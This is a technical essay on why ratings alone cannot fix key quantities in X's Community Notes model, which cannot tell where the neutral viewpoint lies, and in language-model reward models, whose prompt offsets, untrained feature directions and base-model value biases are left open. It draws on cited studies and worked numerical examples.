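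The 12 raters in the earlier example all share one viewpoint, with a true position of +0.5. Assume that each has previously rated notes with clear viewpoints, at −0.5 or +0.5. Laprevotte's round figures of three million notes and 1.5 million raters imply about 120 ratings per person. If X scales the penalty on raters' viewpoints by that average, the penalty has a weight of about 3.6, and the model places the raters and scores the note as follows.

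| Earlier ratings per person | Fitted viewpoint of each rater | Note's helpfulness iₙ | Note's viewpoint fₙ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.46 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| 50 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| Very many | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.67 |

Twelve partisans with ten earlier ratings each would get the note past both the helpfulness threshold and the viewpoint limit, but if they each had 50 earlier ratings, the note would fail both.

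X has a filter to guard against the case in the first row of the table. According to documentation from 2024, X counts a person's ratings in the final round of scoring only if they have made at least ten ratings and at least 66% of their relevant early ratings match the notes' provisional status. This excludes brand-new accounts, but in the example the model can still place a person who passes the filter much too close to neutral.

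An account could, in principle, stay neutral for much longer, because a rating reveals a person's viewpoint only if the note has one. Someone who rated only uncontroversial notes, such as corrections to a misattributed photograph, would build a good record while their fitted viewpoint stayed near zero. Their first rating of a political note would then carry full weight. Laprevotte cites research in which accounts manipulated the algorithm by feigning agreement across the political divide. The further checks on a note may catch some of these attempts, and X also compares a note's score with the one it gets from randomly sampled raters.

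Laprevotte's simulations give mixed evidence on whether new accounts help an attacker more than established ones. Ten new accounts could push 32.1% of pending notes over Core's threshold, compared with 18.3% for ten established accounts. Five new accounts could push only 2.1% over, compared with 4.0% for five established ones.

Quality-sensitive factorization doesn't remove this problem, because a new rater starts with a neutral viewpoint and the full weight of 1. With the penalty Goyal and colleagues used, a rater whose ratings carry no information keeps more than half of that weight until they have rated about 24 notes with scores around 0.3 or −0.3.

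The precedent rule has the opposite default. In Laprevotte's tests, it excluded ratings from anyone who had no fitted viewpoint when the test period began. This keeps new accounts from having any influence, but it also discards honest ratings from newcomers, and that loss matters most for notes with only a few ratings.

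## Can ratings alone show which raters are neutral?

Community Notes starts new raters at a viewpoint of zero and treats zero as neutral. As someone's ratings accumulate, the model can estimate how far their viewpoint is from other raters' viewpoints. But *Can Ideologues Agree on Quality?* (Gamba, Ha and colleagues, 2026) proves that ratings alone can't determine which viewpoint is neutral, and works out where the model puts the neutral point instead.

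### The same ratings, different qualities

Their analysis uses a simplified version of the Community Notes model, in which all raters are equally lenient:

rating = q + u × v

Here q is the note's quality (X calls it helpfulness), v is the note's leaning, and u is the rater's viewpoint. Negative values of v and u mean left, and positive values mean right. A neutral rater has u = 0, so their ratings depend only on quality.

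Now subtract any constant γ from every rater's viewpoint, and add γ × v to every note's quality. The predicted rating becomes

(q + γv) + (u − γ) × v = q + u × v

The two changes cancel, so every rating stays the same. Gamba and colleagues illustrate this with three raters and two notes. Note A has a quality of 0.8 and a leaning of −1, and Note B has a quality of 0.6 and a leaning of +1.

| Rater's viewpoint | Viewpoint after a shift of 1 | Rating of Note A | Rating of Note B |
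|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −1.5 | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| 0 | −1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 1 | −1.2 | 2.6 |

Before the shift, the middle rater is neutral and Note A is better than Note B. After a shift of 1, Note A's quality is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2 and Note B's is 0.6 + 1 = 1.6, so Note B is better, and the middle rater counts as left-wing. Both sets of values fit the six ratings perfectly.

Any shift above 0.1 puts Note B ahead. For any two notes with different leanings, some shift reverses their order, so no method that uses only ratings can always rank them correctly. The ratings do determine the order of notes with the same leaning, because a shift changes their qualities equally.

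### How the penalties choose the neutral point

Since every shift fits the ratings equally well, the regularizer decides between them. The penalty on raters' viewpoints is smallest when those viewpoints average zero, which pulls the neutral point towards the average rater. The penalty on quality is smallest when the shift adds little to the notes' qualities, which pulls the neutral point back towards the true one. Gamba and colleagues show that the two pulls balance at

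γ = μ / (1 + κρσ²/τ²)

- μ is the average rater's viewpoint, measured from true neutrality.
- κ is the penalty on quality divided by the penalty on raters' viewpoints.
- ρ is the number of notes per rater.
- σ² is the average squared leaning of the notes.
- τ is a scale factor that the fit also chooses, because doubling all viewpoints and halving all leanings leaves the ratings unchanged.

The denominator is always above 1, so the neutral point lies between true neutrality and the average rater. In the example, the average viewpoint is 0.5. With equal penalties, γ is about 0.26, and the regularizer reverses the notes' true order, giving Note A a quality of 0.54 and Note B 0.86.

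A smaller κ moves the neutral point closer to the average rater. In the limit, the scores rank notes exactly as a plain average of everyone's ratings would, with Note A at 0.3 and Note B at 1.1. That may be a reasonable aim if the raters represent the public, but it isn't what the viewpoint term was meant to do.

A larger κ moves the neutral point towards the true one only if quality and leaning are uncorrelated. A very heavy penalty on quality leads to whichever shift removes any correlation between them, so if one side really writes better notes, it loses its advantage. In the example, where the left-leaning note is better, an extreme κ produces a shift of 0.1 and a tie. A larger κ also shrinks all the scores towards zero, so eventually no note would reach a fixed publication threshold such as 0.40.

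The theorem has several other conditions:

- Ratings follow the formula exactly, with one dimension of viewpoint, and everybody rates every note.
- The notes average zero in both quality and leaning.
- Any differences in raters' leniency average out and are unrelated to viewpoint.
- The penalties are vanishingly small, with fixed ratios between them.

Under these conditions, the model ranks every possible set of notes correctly if and only if the average rater is neutral. Gamba and colleagues compare this to Condorcet's jury theorem, which says that a majority vote finds the truth when voters are independent and more often right than wrong. If the average rater isn't neutral, adding a little noise to the ratings doesn't remove the resulting ranking errors.

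Community Notes doesn't meet all these conditions, but the formula gives a rough estimate of the size of the effect. X's penalty on a note's helpfulness is five times its penalty on viewpoints. If X scales both penalties as the last section assumed, and notes typically have fitted leanings of 0.4 to 0.5 in either direction, the neutral point lies about halfway between true neutrality and the average rater.

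If the average rater is 0.2 to the right of neutral, the neutral point moves by 0.1. This adds 0.05 to the score of a note with a leaning of +0.5 and subtracts 0.05 from the score of a note with a leaning of −0.5. In Laprevotte's rebuilt model, the median published note cleared the threshold by 0.016, so an error of this size could change many verdicts.

### The simulations

Nobody knows the true quality of real notes, so Gamba and colleagues tested the theorem on simulated ones. They generated noisy ratings of 100 notes by 101 raters, varied the raters' average viewpoint from −2 to 2, and ran each setting ten times. With equal penalties and an average viewpoint of 2, the theorem predicted a neutral point at 0.80. Two ways of measuring it gave 0.72 and 0.78.

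The ratio of penalties had about the predicted effect. At an average viewpoint of 2, the theory predicts that the neutral point falls from 1.82 to 0.09 as κ rises from 0.1 to 10. One measure of the neutral point fell from 1.69 to 0.04, while the other fell further than predicted at high κ. Changing the average leaning of the notes had no effect, which fits the theory, since the neutral point depends on who the raters are.

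To measure the harm, they compared the model's ten highest-scoring notes with the ten that were truly best. They also generated ratings in three ways that broke the model's assumptions.

| How raters respond to a note's leaning | Quality lost, neutral average | Quality lost, average viewpoint of ±2 |
|---|---|---|
| As the model assumes | 0.7% | 21% |
| With a second, unrelated source of disagreement | 0.5% | 44% |
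| Ratings fall with the squared distance between rater and note | 14% | 16% |
| Extreme raters also favour extreme notes on either side | 12% | 50% |

An average viewpoint of 2 is extreme, since it puts about 98% of the raters on one side. The bottom two rows are more worrying, because the model failed to recover the best notes even when the average rater was neutral. In the distance version, this happens because −(u − v)² expands to 2uv − u² − v², and the model counts the −v² as part of the note's quality. It therefore underrates every note with a strong leaning, however good the note is.

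In a version closer to Community Notes, where raters could only answer helpful or not helpful, the neutral point still moved with the raters' average viewpoint. When that average was 2, the two measures gave 0.77 and 0.57, compared with a predicted 0.79.

### Why more ratings don't help

The prior on a note's helpfulness accounts for 47% of the weight in the note's score after ten ratings, but only 0.9% after 1,000. The prior that sets the default neutral point doesn't fade, because the ratings fit equally well wherever that point is placed, however many there are. It can therefore still decide the verdict on a note with thousands of ratings.

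Statisticians call this problem partial or set identification, meaning that even unlimited data would only narrow the answer to a set of possibilities. *SVARs with breaks* (2024), a paper on economic time series, notes that the prior's effect disappears with enough data in ordinary models but not in set-identified ones. According to *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification* (2016), the data locate the region of possible answers and the prior determines the result within it. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) calls that part of the prior "unrevisable".

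Weakening the penalties doesn't help either, although it would in a star average. Dividing every penalty by 1,000 leaves the neutral point where it was, because only the ratios between the penalties matter. When Gamba and colleagues varied the overall strength of the penalties 200-fold, one measure of the neutral point stayed between 0.69 and 0.74.

With no penalties, the result would depend on the model's starting values and on how the software searches for the best fit. Something similar happened in simulations with weak penalties. For low values of κ, the theory put the neutral point between 1.2 and 1.8, but the software stopped near 0.89. The ratings did not help move the estimate toward the predicted values, and the weak penalties moved it too slowly, so it came close only with stronger penalties.

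More data can make the default look better founded than it is. With more raters, the model estimates the average viewpoint more precisely, so the neutral point becomes more stable. If someone split the ratings in half at random and fitted the model to each half, the two sets of scores might agree closely and still share the same error.

### What the theorem leaves out

Gamba and colleagues analyse only the core model, while X adds filters and several other models. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) list some of these additions in *Two Fault Lines*. One filter reduces the damage by limiting a note's viewpoint to 0.5 in either direction. Two notes that pass it differ in viewpoint by less than 1, so a shift of 0.1 changes the gap between their scores by less than 0.1.

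However, this limit depends on where zero is on the leaning scale, which the ratings don't determine either. Subtracting a constant from every note's leaning and adjusting each rater's leniency to match leaves all the ratings unchanged. This shift doesn't affect quality, but it changes which notes fall within the limit.

X's check on people's early ratings also moves the neutral point if it excludes more people from one side, because the neutral point moves with the average viewpoint.

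Missing ratings can create more than one neutral point. If two language communities never rate the same notes, each community's neutral point can shift separately without changing any rating, as with the French and Korean films that nobody compared. The penalties would then set each neutral point based on that community's average rater.

### Bringing in outside evidence

Because ratings alone can't show which raters are neutral, we need another way to identify them. Gamba and colleagues discuss three possibilities, each requiring its own assumption.

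Expert labels are the most direct option. If an expert establishes that Note A is better than Note B by 0.2, that rules out every shift except zero, so in principle one pair of notes with different leanings is enough. But this assumes the expert is neutral. An expert with a viewpoint of 2 would put Note B ahead by 3.8, and that viewpoint would become the model's neutral point. Goyal and colleagues point out that truth labels on political notes are likely to draw criticism from one or both camps. An advantage of expert labels is that everyone can see who chose the experts.

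A platform could instead require approval from both sides, an idea that Ovadya and Thorburn develop in *Bridging Systems* (2023). *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), about work with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, describes a simple version that ranks each statement by its lowest approval rate in any group. Applied to average ratings from a left group with viewpoint L and a right group with viewpoint R, the rule gives a note the score

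q + ((L + R)/2) × v − ((R − L)/2) × |v|

The last term penalizes any leaning, so the notes that score well tend to be good ones with little leaning, which a misplaced neutral point affects least. But the rule also has a neutral point, halfway between the groups, as the middle term shows. In the example, the left rater is at −0.5 and the right rater at 2, so the midpoint is 0.75 and Note B wins with 0.1 to Note A's −1.2. If the raters were at −1 and 1, Note A would win with −0.2 to Note B's −0.4.

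Someone therefore has to decide which raters belong to each side, and whether the two sides are equally far from neutral. For Israelis and Palestinians, group membership is clear without ratings. On X, the model infers viewpoints from ratings, so the dividing line depends on the neutral point that the rule is supposed to correct.

The rule can also keep accurate notes from being published if one side dislikes them. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of participation across languages, cites a Center for Countering Digital Hate report in which 74% of accurate notes debunking election misinformation failed to win enough agreement for publication. Some may simply have lacked ratings.

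The third possibility is evidence about the note itself, such as whether it cites sources. If citations reliably indicate quality, they determine q directly, and no shift can change it. Andreou and Sirivianos cite research in which notes with an external link had 2.33 times higher odds of a helpful rating. This shows that raters like links, but their ratings may partly reflect their own viewpoints, so the ratings can't establish that links indicate quality equally well on both sides.

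Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the Community Notes model to 212.9 million ratings and found a second dimension of disagreement, largely independent of left and right, which they interpret as trust in institutions. In a related test, adding a second dimension reduced the error in predicting unseen ratings by 6%. A platform that gave credit for links to official sources would probably favour one end of that dimension.

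The second dimension already matters for publication. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided people politically, X published 71.5% of those with the least disagreement on the second dimension and 11.7% of those with the most. Some of the notes with the most disagreement may have been worse. Adding the dimension to X's model wouldn't solve the neutrality problem, because each dimension needs its own neutral point.

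### When disagreement costs a rater influence

So far we have treated raters' viewpoints as fixed, but a platform's rules can change how people rate. In September 2022, Community Notes introduced Rating Impact, a score that rises when a person's ratings match notes' eventual status and falls when they don't. New contributors need a minimum score before they can write notes. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed raters' viewpoints from before and after the change to see how it affected people who disagreed with the majority.

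The share of raters on the minority side fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. This alone is weak evidence that raters changed their behaviour, because new people had joined and the neutral point may have moved. Alimohammadi and colleagues therefore compared people who had been rating before October 2022 with people who joined over the next three months. By January, the earlier group had moved about 0.05 towards the majority, while the newcomers had hardly moved. This comparison is more convincing because a change in the neutral point would have moved both groups equally.

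Minority raters also seem to have avoided controversial notes. In the 12 weeks after the change, the share of their ratings that went to controversial notes fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters. Over a somewhat longer period, the share of posts that received a Helpful note rose by 13.7 points on uncontroversial topics and by 6.5 points on controversial ones.

The study can't prove that Rating Impact caused all this, because the platform relaxed its standard for helpfulness at about the same time and made notes visible to all US users in October 2022. But we would expect this pattern if people were protecting their scores.

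Alimohammadi and colleagues consider raters who report a weighted average of their honest opinion and the consensus they expect. For example, someone who would honestly give a note 0.2, expects a consensus of 0.8, and puts 70% of the weight on their own opinion will report 0.38. The researchers prove that when people rate this way, the model's estimates of helpfulness can remain wrong no matter how many ratings it receives.

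This could make a misplaced neutral point worse. The neutral point helps decide which notes become Helpful, and those outcomes determine which raters gain influence. If minority raters conform or leave, the average viewpoint moves further towards the majority, and the regularizer moves the neutral point in the same direction. Neither team tested this feedback loop.

People moving towards the centre can also be read more favourably. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, studied Community Notes' earlier switch from majority voting to its current kind of algorithm. They compared 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors before and after the switch, and found that the estimated viewpoints of both became less polarized. People may have become fairer or learned what the algorithm rewards, and the estimated viewpoints would look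 much the same either way.

Alimohammadi and colleagues propose weighting raters by consistency instead of agreement with the majority. Their method fits the usual model, measures how far each person's ratings typically fall from its predictions, and refits the model with more weight on people whose ratings are closer to the predictions. Someone who often disagrees with the majority can keep their influence if their ratings are predictable. On ratings from July 2023 to June 2024, the method reduced the average error in predicting the next week's ratings by 5.7%.

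Predictable raters aren't necessarily good judges. Goyal and colleagues tested a similar weighting and found that it gave more influence to people with extreme viewpoints, since a pure partisan is easy to predict. If one side has more such people, the weighting would move the average viewpoint towards that side. Alimohammadi and colleagues prove that their method finds notes' true helpfulness when people rate honestly, but they assume that the platform already knows the average rater's true viewpoint.

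## What does a reward model score on a prompt unlike its training data?

Community Notes gives an unrated note a score of zero, so anyone can tell that the score is a default. A reward model, which scores a language model's answers, gives every answer a specific number, and nothing about the number shows whether anyone has judged an answer to a similar prompt. People's preferences only partly determine that number, and a penalty or the network's starting state determines the rest.

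### How developers build a reward model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts it into a list of numbers, called features here. Its final layer uses these features to predict the next token. To make a reward model, developers usually take a language model that can already follow instructions and replace the final layer with a linear head, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to get a single score. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as the most common design.

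The training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a record of which one a person preferred. As in the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two scores gives the predicted preference. Let r(x, y) be the score of answer y to prompt x, let y⁺ be the preferred answer and let y⁻ be the other one. The loss for the pair is

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z)

The loss is large when the model ranks the pair wrongly and close to zero when the preferred answer scores much higher. Gradient descent changes the model's weights in small steps that reduce the average loss.

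For InstructGPT, OpenAI collected rankings of four to nine answers for prompts in a set of 33,000. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 comparisons, but they overlap heavily. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that the reward model overfitted after a single pass when the team shuffled all the comparisons, but not when they kept each ranking's comparisons together. Most developers still train on the data only once. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found that a second pass can help, and eight of their 18 best reward models were trained with a second pass.

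### Adding a constant to every answer

Suppose a reward model gives two answers to a cooking question scores of 3 and 2, and two answers to a legal question scores of −1 and −2. It predicts a 73% preference for the first answer in both cases. If we add 4 to both legal scores, the predictions and the loss stay the same.

In general, any function C(x) of the prompt can be added to the score:

(r(x, y⁺) + C(x)) − (r(x, y⁻) + C(x)) = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)

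Reward models have the same problem as the French and Korean films. Nobody compares an answer to a cooking question with an answer to a legal one, so adding a constant to the scores of every answer to one prompt wouldn't contradict any of the preference data. More preference pairs of the same kind would not help, because they would also compare only answers to the same prompt.

The offset cancels whenever a developer compares answers to one prompt, for example by generating 16 answers and keeping the one with the highest score. In theory it also cancels in preference training, where the usual goal is a language model that gives each answer a probability proportional to its original probability times an exponential of its score. Adding the same offset to every answer's score multiplies all of these products by the same factor, which disappears when the probabilities are scaled to add up to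 one.

The offset matters when a developer compares scores from different prompts. Keeping only answers that score above zero, for example, would keep both cooking answers and discard both legal ones, though nothing in the preference data justifies this. Offsets also interfere with combining several reward models, as Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* If three models have offsets of −5, 0 and 5 on some prompt and otherwise differ by only a point or two, the median score always comes from the middle model, and the other two don't affect the ranking.

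It can also make models look more different than they are. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings. The models gave widely varying scores to one answer about who created Superman. Some of this may be real disagreement about quality, but ten models that agreed on every ranking could produce the same spread.

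Developers set the zero point in several ways. OpenAI shifted InstructGPT's reward model so that answers written by its contractors scored zero on average. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes the same adjustment with reference summaries, and *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes setting both the mean and the spread of the scores. Each method applies the same adjustment to every prompt, so the gap between the cooking and legal scores remains.

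The remedy in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* is to subtract from each answer's score the average score of the language model's own answers to the same prompt. This removes C(x) completely, even on an unfamiliar prompt, but it requires generating and scoring enough answers to estimate the average.

A penalty during training is cheaper. Eisenstein and colleagues add a small multiple of

(r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))²

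to the loss, which pulls the two scores in each pair towards opposite sides of zero. *ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024), a paper on training a Chinese language model, describes a similar term as a Gaussian prior with a mean of zero on the scores. That team added it because the scores fluctuated during training.

The penalty treats a prompt with two excellent answers the same as a prompt with two dreadful ones. This builds in an assumption about quality, as did the prior that made the average French film tie with the average Korean one. The penalty also applies only to training prompts, so on a very different prompt the offset is whatever the network happens to produce.

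### Directions that no training pair covers

The second gap can affect the ranking of answers to a single prompt. Suppose developers keep the features fixed and train only the head. The score is then w · h, where h is the list of features and w is the list of weights. Each step of gradient descent on a pair changes the weights by

step size × predicted chance of the wrong choice × (h⁺ − h⁻)

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) derive in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* how training on a preferred and a rejected answer changes the score of a new answer. The score rises if the new answer's features line up better with those of the preferred answer than with those of the rejected one. It doesn't change if the new answer's features are at right angles to the difference between the two answers' features.

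So the weights move only along differences between paired answers. If the two answers in every pair have equal amounts of some feature, its weight keeps its initial value, even if the feature is common in the data. The prompt offset is one example, because it depends only on the prompt and is therefore the same for both answers.

A reward model might have two features, clarity and rhyme. In every training pair, the preferred answer scores 1 higher on clarity and neither answer rhymes, so h⁺ − h⁻ is (1, 0). Training raises the weight on clarity to 3, which gives the clearer answer in each pair a 95% predicted probability of being preferred, and doesn't change the weight on rhyme. A user then asks for a birthday verse. One answer doesn't rhyme and has features (0.6, 0), and the other rhymes but is a little less clear, with features (0.4, 1).

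| Final weight on rhyme | Where it comes from | Plain answer | Rhyming answer | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | initial value | 1.8 | 2.0 | rhyming |
| −0.8 | initial value | 1.8 | 0.4 | plain |
| 0 | weight decay | 1.8 | 1.2 | plain |

The rhyming answer wins only if the initial weight on rhyme is above 0.6. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) describes a standard way to draw the initial weights from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√(d + 1), where d is the number of features. With two features, the rhyming answer would win in about 15% of training runs. All the runs would fit the training pairs equally well.

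The zero in the last row comes from weight decay, which multiplies every weight by a number slightly below 1 at each step. It plays the same role as the squared penalty on star ratings. The training pairs counteract the decay for the clarity weight but not for the rhyme weight, which therefore falls towards zero. Weight decay thus acts as a prior that rhyme has no value unless human feedback shows otherwise.

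In practice, that can take far longer than training lasts. Huang and colleagues trained on 92,858 comparisons in batches of 64, or about 1,450 steps, with step sizes of at most 0.000003. If we assume a decay setting of 0.01, the default in the software library PyTorch, a weight affected only by decay would shrink by about 0.002% over the whole run. Halving it would take more than 20 million steps. In a run like this one, the initial weights would therefore determine the score, and the prior would have almost no effect.

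### Why the argument is only approximate

Most developers train the whole network, which changes the features as well as the head. Training the model on clarity also alters the layers that compute the features of rhyming text, so the score of a rhyming answer can change even though no training pair contained one. Razin and colleagues note that the extra terms depend on the network's design and are hard to interpret. Their experiments trained all the layers, and the results still matched the main predictions of the simpler theory.

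The usual optimizers also adjust the step size for each weight separately. The weight on a single unseen feature still doesn't change, but the weights can change along an unseen direction that combines several features.

Directions completely absent from the data are probably rare, too. Huang and colleagues' smallest model has 2,048 features, and 92,858 differences between answers are likely to have at least a small component in every direction. A direction that appears in a few dozen pairs is a more realistic worry, because a single pass through the data moves the model only a little along it.

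The head can stay close to its random starting values even in directions that the training data covers well. With the settings above, each weight in the smallest model's head can move by only roughly a tenth of its typical starting size. Most of the learning must therefore happen in the layers below, as the features adapt to the head. This makes it difficult to infer a reward model's defaults from its head.

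Huang and colleagues give an example of scores that the training data don't determine. Their loss uses only the score at the marker that ends an answer, but the model can produce a score after any token. For one summary, a model gave 0.65 at the end marker and as low as −7.04 partway through. The partway scores were almost always negative in every model they looked at, although no human feedback had trained the models to score that way. A developer who scored an answer cut off before its end marker would probably get a low number for this reason alone.

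### Accuracy on unfamiliar prompts and answers

A reward model can still work where it has little training data. Its pretrained features group texts with similar meanings, so a preference learned from one answer often carries over to a similar one.

In a small test, Razin and colleagues trained reward models on prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. They marked four agreeing answers as preferred and four disagreeing answers as rejected, then reworded the answers with different tokens but the same meaning. Reward models with a linear head ranked every reworded pair correctly, though agreement is easy to distinguish from disagreement.

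The InstructGPT team tested how well reward models predict the preferences of new people. It divided its contractors into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% for the new people, compared with 72.4% for those who had supplied the training data. Two contractors agreed only about 73% of the time, so there was little room to do better.

Changes in the text itself reduce performance more. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested an older reward model based on DeBERTa, a language model from Microsoft, on summaries of English posts. They translated the posts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German.

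| Prompt | Answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% |

When LeVine and colleagues replaced words in the prompt at random, the reward model's accuracy fell less than they expected, even when they replaced every word. The model must have been judging the summaries largely without reference to the posts. It can therefore pick out a better-written summary, but it fails when the better summary is the one that fits the post.

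Razin and colleagues ran a broader test with six language models of one to eight billion parameters. They compared the usual design with an implicit reward model, which has no head and scores an answer by how much preference training has raised its probability.

| Training data | Test | With a linear head | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | New chat prompts | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Same prompts, answers reworded or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
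| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | New problems from the same source | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Problems from another source | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

With a linear head, the reward models trained on mathematics transferred well to other mathematics. They also gave every chat answer a score, but on chat and code they did no better than guessing, which would score 50%.

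The better design depends on the type of change. The implicit models did worse with new wording but better when the subject changed from chat to mathematics and code. However, *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) reports that they did worse after another change of subject, from summaries of Reddit posts to summaries of news articles. Two models trained on the same preferences can therefore rank the answers to a new kind of prompt differently because of how they compute the score.

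### Results on RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 to test reward models on new material. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts come from previously unpublished real conversations. In most of the test, the reward model must give its highest score to the one correct answer out of four, so guessing would score 25%. The leading models on the older RewardBench scored at least 20 points lower on RewardBench 2.

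The best model in Malik and colleagues' paper, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 84.1%. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) still names it as the leader. It scored 98.4% at spotting off-topic answers and 96.7% on safety, but 77.6% on mathematics and 66.3% on precise instructions such as avoiding a certain letter. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model asked to judge the answers, averaged 79.5% but did better on mathematics, with 89.8%.

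One part of the benchmark directly tests for arbitrary preferences. When a prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, a good reward model should score every correct colour above every wrong answer without strongly favouring red over green. The Skywork model scored 81.2% on this part, and the best score in the paper's main table was 90.6%.

These results are encouraging for everyday prompts, including new ones. They also predict performance in use. Across 113 reward models, the average score correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers each model picked from 16 candidates.

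Benchmark scores predicted the results of preference training much less well. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same language model, which had averaged 54.1 on nine tasks beforehand. Most reasonably good reward models raised that average to around 60. But the gain shrank sharply when the reward model had been trained on different prompts from those used in preference training, or built on a different base model from the language model's. Because of this, some of the benchmark's top scorers produced little or no improvement.

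### Values from the base model

The base model, the language model a reward model starts from, affects the reward model's value biases as well as its accuracy. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer.

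In earlier work from 2025, the group compared two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same preference data. The model built on Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and the one built on Llama to versions of "Freedom".

The new study used 54 versions of the question and word lists from psychology. One list covers agency, with words such as "success" and "skills", and the other covers communion, with words such as "friends" and "relationships". Reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher than those built on Gemma did, and communion words lower. The pattern flipped when the question asked for the worst thing ever, as expected if the rankings reflect values and not just how common the words are. The differences were medium-sized. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens for the Gemma group included five about communion and none about agency, while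 those for the Llama group included 3.7 about communion and 2.3 about agency.

Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the probabilities that Llama and Gemma themselves give to these words, before and after instruction tuning. The gap between "Freedom" and "Love" appeared in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models and was generally wider for larger models.

They then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. In a run with about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training, and then stayed roughly constant. Runs with more data ended with a smaller gap, and removing most of it took about 100,000 pairs.

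This looks like shrinkage, with the base model as the prior and the preference pairs as the ratings. But the base model's influence doesn't fade as reliably as the prior in a star average. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both of the others after 100,000 pairs. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed strikingly from each other after more than 630,000. That team had used a penalty to preserve the base model's language abilities, which may also have preserved its values. Comparisons of answers about cooking or code also rarely provide any evidence on whether love is greater than freedom.

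One-word answers are an artificial test, although the group's earlier work found similar patterns in answers of up to nine tokens. Most of these questions also have no correct answer. If both base models are defensible choices, the prior determines whether "Love" or "Freedom" ranks higher.

### Priors and accidents

A developer can state a real prior before training, give reasons for it and try another value. Weight decay and the penalty that centres scores on zero are both priors in this sense. A random initial weight is not, because it doesn't reflect anyone's belief. Nobody thinks rhyme deserves a weight of 0.8, and a different random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices, would give a different weight. The distribution of initial weights has a stated mean of zero, but each trained model uses a single draw from it.

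The base model falls somewhere between the two. Its effects persist when the seed changes, and developers choose it deliberately. But they usually choose it for its performance, and nobody could have described its bias toward freedom over love without a search like the one Christian and colleagues carried out.

Part of what a base model contributes is also accidental. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained the language model T5 five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the sample of text. They then trained five reward models from each copy, using different seeds, for a total of 25 per task and size. On data like their training data, the 25 were about equally accurate. At the largest size, their accuracy on summaries of Reddit posts averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

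When choosing the best of 16 new answers, two reward models from different pretraining runs picked different answers more than half the time. Some of these disagreements were probably between answers of similar quality. But the answers one reward model chose also got clearly lower scores from models from other pretraining runs than from models from the same run, and this gap remained at the largest model size. Agreement fell further as preference training moved the language model's answers away from the kind people had judged.

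A test on familiar data can't detect such accidents, because all 25 models pass it. Changing the seed only in the last stage of training would also miss many of them, since reward models from the same pretraining run share some of their errors.

### Length, hedging and agreement

A third kind of gap arises when two features always appear together in the training data. Suppose the preferred answer in every pair is both correct and long, and the other is neither, so the feature difference is (1, 1). Training then raises both weights by the same amount. If the weights start at 0.3 for correctness and 0.5 for length and each gains 1.5, a short correct answer ends up scoring 1.8 and a long wrong one 2.0. More pairs of this kind would raise both scores without changing their order, because the data don't show which feature people were rewarding. With enough weight decay, the two answers would tie.

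Real data are less extreme, but people do tend to prefer longer answers, and developers know this. The ChatGLM team, for example, balanced the lengths of the answers in its training pairs. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models, including the leader on RewardBench 2, to see whether such efforts have worked. On school mathematics problems, they compared a wrong answer with a correct one, in both a concise version of about 170 words and a padded version of about 480.

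The older DeBERTa model did no better than chance when the correct answer was concise, but usually picked it when it was padded. Several newer models had the opposite bias and picked the correct answer less often when it was padded. Their developers had selected training data to remove the default preference for length and seem to have overcorrected.

Bias toward confident answers was a more consistent problem. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of the correct answer, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. All five models also preferred the confident version of a wrong answer to the hedged version. Penalizing hedging may be reasonable on questions that the language model can answer easily, but it does more harm on unfamiliar ones, where doubt is more often justified.

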